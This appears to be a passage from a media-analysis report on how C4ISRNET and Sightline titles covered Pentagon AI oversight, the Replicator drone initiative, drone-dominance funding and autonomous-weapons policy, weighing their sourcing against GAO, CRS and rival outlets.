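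Judging by their headlines and summaries, three of the eight newest items on the AI page were based on what a single official or commander said. Michael was one. The others were Ukraine's defense AI chief, who predicted a new kind of warfare, and an American general who said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". Three more items appear to have started from documents: an inventory of AI systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a lawsuit over a data center and a watchdog's finding of understaffing. The remaining two were a report on a Marine Corps training requirement and an opinion piece about China. This is a healthier mix of sources than the 2023 articles would suggest, though eight headlines are weak evidence.

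### Three posts out of ten

GAO's October 2026 report examined what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The CDAO has a division for this work. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist, and the office had filled three of them by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the program's 64 planned pieces of work were unfinished.

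The council that coordinates the program did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems in those months that they could have handled better together. The council has since resumed meeting but still has no charter, so no rule sets how often it must meet.

GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI project each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and four said their offices had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. GAO warned against generalizing from ten projects to hundreds. Still, the respondents are responsible for these systems, and they would rely on monitoring to discover, for instance,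 that a targeting program had started to mislabel objects.

The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the empty posts had become unnecessary. The council also stopped meeting before Hegseth took office. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* records that Hegseth has redefined responsible AI as truthful, secure and lawful AI, and that he added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". That change of policy could still be part of the reason for the vacancies, since a department that wants fewer restrictions may want fewer people writing them.

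Sightline reported the findings a week after GAO published them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the staffing figure in its summary. The summary refers a little loosely to "the Pentagon office tapped in 2022" to oversee responsible AI. Readers could take this to mean the whole CDAO, but the ten positions belong to one division inside it.

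The article's main version is at Military Times and is tagged for that title, the four service papers and Defense News, but not for C4ISRNET, whose readers include the people who build and buy these systems. A week earlier, Sightline had used tags for all eight titles on Oliverio's story about Hegseth's $50 billion request. The contrast is awkward for C4ISRNET, but it does not show that anyone kept the story from its readers. Sightline also left out Federal Times, an obvious place for a story about a staffing shortage in a government office. The choice may therefore have been routine or careless. C4ISRNET could also have covered the report in a separate article.

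### The polygraph investigation

That month, Sightline did send C4ISRNET one probing article about the Pentagon's use of AI. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?* (Sternstein, 2026) started from declassified slides and earlier Defense Department statements, which showed that as of July the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate how trustworthy its staff were by analyzing their writing, voices and faces.

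Starting in its summary, the article reported critics' view that reading minds from speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions has no scientific backing and will compound errors. A program that mistakes nervousness for deceit, for example, adds its own mistakes to the examiner's. The caption under the main picture also raised a possible threat to civil liberties. The article could report these concerns without an official announcement.

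When Defense News asked for a response to concerns about the slides, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, replied that its current research on modernizing the polygraph did not include generative AI or large language models. The denial covered only "active research and development" on one project. It did not rule out other kinds of AI or work outside that project, so Sternstein's headline reasonably kept the question mark.

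This is good evidence that C4ISRNET's readers get more than the official version. Sightline's shared newsroom deserves more of the credit than C4ISRNET itself, since the article's main version is at Military Times and the questions were sent in the name of Defense News.

### A new name and fewer details

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The change followed a September executive order from Trump telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which drew on the department's announcement, reported that existing programs and contracts would continue, and quoted Stanley as saying the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would surpass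 human beings in general, and the order did not bring any such system into service.

Sightline covered the change five days later in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), which reported that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate. The article has tags for Military Times and the four service papers, but not for C4ISRNET or Defense News. As with the GAO story, C4ISRNET may have published its own article.

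DefenseScoop published later but found out more. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, compared the office's new website with earlier versions and found that most of the office's leaders were no longer listed. The leadership page now named only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running the Maven Smart System and did not provide a current organization chart.

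Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI startup, told Vincent that reorganizing was normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Companies like Kong's have a practical reason to want to know whom to call. Vincent also quoted an unnamed former military official who feared that secrecy could lead to misuse of AI.

The article's most striking claim is that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's program director. It came from one anonymous source, and the Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied it. The names missing from the website are firmer evidence, because anyone who saved the old page can compare it with the new one. DefenseScoop had reported the appointment of a new Maven director in August, so Vincent already had a name to ask about when the site changed in November.

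## Replicator and the push for mass-produced drones

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised that the Pentagon would field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. They would be "small, smart, cheap and many" and help overcome China's advantage in numbers, as Bertuca (2023) reported in *DOD reveals new initiative to rapidly mass-produce autonomous weapon systems*. The Pentagon called them "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing many. The Defense Innovation Unit (2023), or DIU, which brings commercial technology into the military, gave the target as "multiple thousands across multiple domains", so boats and underwater craft would count as well as aircraft.

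Hicks called the initiative Replicator, and it had no office of its own. The military services proposed and bought the systems, while DIU coordinated the work and Hicks removed obstacles. The fullest account is in Hicks and Sherman's *Move Fast and Scale* (2026). Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter, so both have an interest in Replicator's reputation. Their account is most persuasive where they admit something awkward.

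### Cost, systems and deliveries

Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives figures that add up to the same amount: a request to move $300 million from other programs, $200 million in the 2024 budget and a request for $500 million in 2025. But the first two sums may overlap. According to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators put money the Pentagon had offered in its transfer request into the 2024 spending bill. The Pentagon and Congress also agreed to acknowledge only an approximate total, lower than the real one. Congress never passed a regular defense budget for 2025, but a July 2025 law included $500 million for the same kind of equipment.

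The Pentagon kept most of the systems it chose for Replicator secret. It confirmed four drones: AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, which circles and then dives onto its target; Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X; and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. It reportedly also chose Anduril's Dive-LD underwater vehicle. Seven companies supplied software for controlling the machines and helping them work together. In September 2024 the Pentagon announced a second phase, Replicator 2, to defend bases and troops against small drones.

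The number of systems delivered by August 2025 is also secret but was probably in the hundreds, according to The Washington Times (2025). Much of the public evidence comes from T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase at DIU and left that summer. In Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, Allen said his team had delivered hundreds of drones, had thousands on contract and was on track when he left.

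The Congressional Research Service also cites one former official for its statement that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds", and links to a Brookings (2025) event where Allen spoke. Responsible Statecraft then used that statement to challenge Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's testimony that Replicator had made "enormous strides". These reports apparently all rest on one person, who had left before the deadline. DefenseScoop (2025) drew on more sources, and several current and former officials suggested to it that the total so far was in the hundreds.

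Replicator therefore probably missed its target. Allen's "mission accomplished" is easier to defend if success means signing contracts for thousands of drones, but Hicks had promised to field them. Hicks and Sherman concede they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough in time.

### Who asked for the numbers

Hicks's August speech launching Replicator was running long, so she moved much of the detail to a second speech, which she gave nine days later at Sightline's Defense News Conference. After that she said far less, though reporters kept asking which systems she had chosen, what they would cost and where the money would come from. Hicks and Sherman write that they deliberately disclosed as little as they could, to keep details from China, and describe the trade press as "hounding their Pentagon sources" for months. Because Hicks and Sherman were withholding the information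 themselves, their account is good evidence that trade reporters pressed for it.

Three days after Replicator's launch, C4ISRNET carried a supportive Defense News opinion piece, Plitsas (2023), *The Pentagon’s Replicator effort to counter China is the right call*. Its summary blamed concerns about the initiative on bureaucratic tradition and an aversion to change. In September C4ISRNET published its own opinion piece, Rahr (2023), *Army of coders needed to make Replicator drone initiative a success*, which argued that producing software and data should be core military skills.

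Judging by their summaries, three news stories written for C4ISRNET itself relied heavily on officials. *US Army mulls attack drones, ground robots for Replicator* (Demarest, 2023) drew on defense officials' views of what robots could do. *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next* (Albon, 2024) relied on a DIU official. In March, *First round of Replicator to heavily feature Army systems, Bush says* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, had called his service the "biggest player" in the first round. Demarest's story and the one about Bush are both tagged with events run by the Association of the United States Army, whose annual show has Sightline as its media partner.

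Access to officials was useful here. Almost seven weeks before the Pentagon announced its first selections, suppliers could learn from Bush's remark which service was likely to be buying.

Defense News, C4ISRNET's sister title, published the budget stories and shared them with C4ISRNET. Robertson (2024) reported the cost in *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* on 11 March 2024, the day officials first disclosed it. Ten days later, in *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*, Albon (2024) compared the amount in the bill with what Hicks had predicted and found it "far less". This is the clearest case of a reporter checking an official's figure, and Albon was C4ISRNET's own specialist, although the story was published by Defense News.

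Albon was right to check the spending bill, which is usually better evidence than a speech. But officials had also managed what the bill disclosed, so the published amount was lower than the real one and part of the gap was artificial. Readers could not have known this in 2024.

In August 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024) reported contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts and more than 50 major subcontracts, a day after Hicks discussed contract awards in a speech. These figures help companies looking for work, but they do not show how many drones had reached the troops. By the end of September, Albon was reporting on Replicator 2 in *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon’s Replicator buying push* (2024), eleven months before the deadline for the first Replicator promise.

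Aviation Week's *Lawmakers, Analysts Raise Concerns About DOD’s Replicator Initiative* covered worries that the plan was not feasible and would take money from higher priorities. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could meet the plan's timetable only in very limited circumstances. Some members of Congress complained that they could not get information. In August 2024 Hicks said the initiative was on track but acknowledged that it still faced trust issues with lawmakers, according to Aviation Week's *Hicks*.

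Defense News also reported doubts from industry. In December 2023, Noah Robertson quoted an executive who dismissed Replicator as "baseless PR spin" without knowing what money was behind it. C4ISRNET and five other Sightline titles later carried his *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (2025). It opens with Hicks saying that people used to ask her whether Replicator could work, but now ask whether it will last. Robertson pointed out that she would soon have no say in that.

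That was in January 2025, seven months before the deadline. A brief search of C4ISRNET's site found no later story on whether the Pentagon had kept its promise, though one may exist. Its competitors Inside Defense, where Maher's article appeared, and DefenseScoop both published estimates of the outcome within days of the deadline.

### From thousands to millions

By then the Pentagon was splitting up Replicator. In August 2025 Hegseth moved Replicator 2 into a new counter-drone task force, JIATF 401. The first phase went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. In December Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said Replicator was "very much alive".

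In June 2026, Hegseth went further and put nearly all of the Pentagon's drone programs under one office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. C4ISRNET carried the Military Times report, Scanlon (2026), *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*. The office covers small drones, unmanned boats, ground robots and counter-drone systems, along with the AI and swarming software that guides them. It also took over JIATF 401 and, with it, the work of Replicator 2. Large aircraft programs stay with the services.

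This reversed one of Hicks's main choices. She had left the buying to the services, partly because Senate appropriators wanted it there and partly because she believed earlier centralized efforts had changed little once they ended. Hegseth's office can move faster if the services were the obstacle, but centralizing the work also gives them less reason to defend the program when the official backing it leaves. Scanlon based the story on a memo and carefully described the limits of the office's authority, which a contractor or program manager would need to know.

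The $50 billion that Hegseth requested in October 2026 is fifty times Replicator's two-year cost. Oliverio explained that Hegseth wanted it as a one-time investment, separate from the $53.6 billion in the 2027 budget request for an initiative called Drone Dominance. Less than a third of that request, $16.9 billion, is for buying unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion is for countering enemy drones and $13.5 billion is for supplying forces under attack. The rest would pay for software that lets machines work together, and for staff and institutions. Oliverio also warned that the $50 billion might not all go to drones, but this caution is missing from the headline.

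Hegseth told the audience that the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year". Oliverio reported this alongside an Army plan from December 2025 to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones, with tens of thousands arriving in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. The two statements may cover different equipment, and Hegseth may have meant the fiscal year that had just begun. Readers can still check the Army's progress against its timetable, whereas nobody outside the Pentagon could check Replicator's.

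So far the evidence is mixed. In July the official responsible for building up the American drone industry admitted that its output was a fraction of Ukraine's, Reuters reported in *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). In August, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that a lack of parts was delaying drones from the winners of the program's first contest. The Pentagon still planned to buy about 60,000 more from the winners of the second, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

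In November the Pentagon announced that the new office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East during the year. More than 24,000 were for defense against drones, and just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The total covers only one regional command, so it cannot disprove Hegseth's forecast, but it shows how a combined count can mislead reporters who don't ask what it includes.

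### What the machines may decide

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. In the version issued in January 2023, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

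The directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and the people who authorize or operate them must follow the law of war. With some exceptions, mainly for defensive systems, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before it enters service. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve every strike.

The meaning of "appropriate" matters a great deal, especially when drones are cheap and numerous. A commander who sends fifty of them to attack any armored vehicle in a valley may make only one decision. Whether that is enough depends on how reliably the software can tell tanks from tractors, and on whether civilians might be driving the tractors. The Congressional Research Service lists compliance with the directive among the issues for Congress to consider about Replicator. It also quotes an official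 who said the software in the second round would help systems collaborate "to create lethal effects". Albon's early story on Replicator's software therefore covered the part of the program where these questions are hardest.

In September 2025 C4ISRNET carried a Defense News story about a much larger aircraft, Anduril's drone wingman, which the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. The main claims in Losey (2025), *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*, come from the company. Diem Salmon, an Anduril vice president, said the aircraft could already taxi by itself at the push of a button. On its first flight, onboard software would fly it along a planned route while people on the ground oversaw it. Anduril said this approach would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process.

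Losey does raise testing, quoting a spokesman for General Atomics, Anduril's rival, who said his company always flies new aircraft by remote control first to collect better data and reduce risk. That is a serious objection, though General Atomics had an interest in making it. Quoting an independent test pilot could have helped readers decide between the two methods.

The disagreement was about flight safety, which has little to do with the law of war. Readers could easily confuse the two because Anduril called its aircraft "semiautonomous". In the directive, that word refers to who selects the targets, but Salmon used it to describe how the aircraft taxis, takes off, flies and lands. A drone could do all of that alone and still need a pilot's permission to fire. By September 2026 the Air Force was planning to have 500 of the first drone wingmen by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force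 plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The plan suggests confidence in the aircraft, but it does not show how well the software works or what the Air Force will let it decide.

The other story, from 30 September 2026, is about a Ukrainian "Manhattan Project" for "killer robots". According to its summary on C4ISRNet's unmanned systems page, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, hopes to have roughly human-shaped robots in combat within six months and to mount an attack without foot soldiers within a year. Anduril, by contrast, was describing an aircraft already in ground tests.

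The Ukrainian headline and summary do not mention reliability, testing or the law of war, and many people browsing the page will read no further. "Killer robot" usually means a machine that chooses whom to attack, but a soldier could steer a humanoid robot from a bunker and decide every shot. The Pentagon's directive does not bind Ukraine, but the law of war does. An assault without infantry raises practical legal questions, such as who would take prisoners. Fedorov's deadlines fall in March and September 2027, when reporters can check whether the robots have arrived and ask who decides when they fire.
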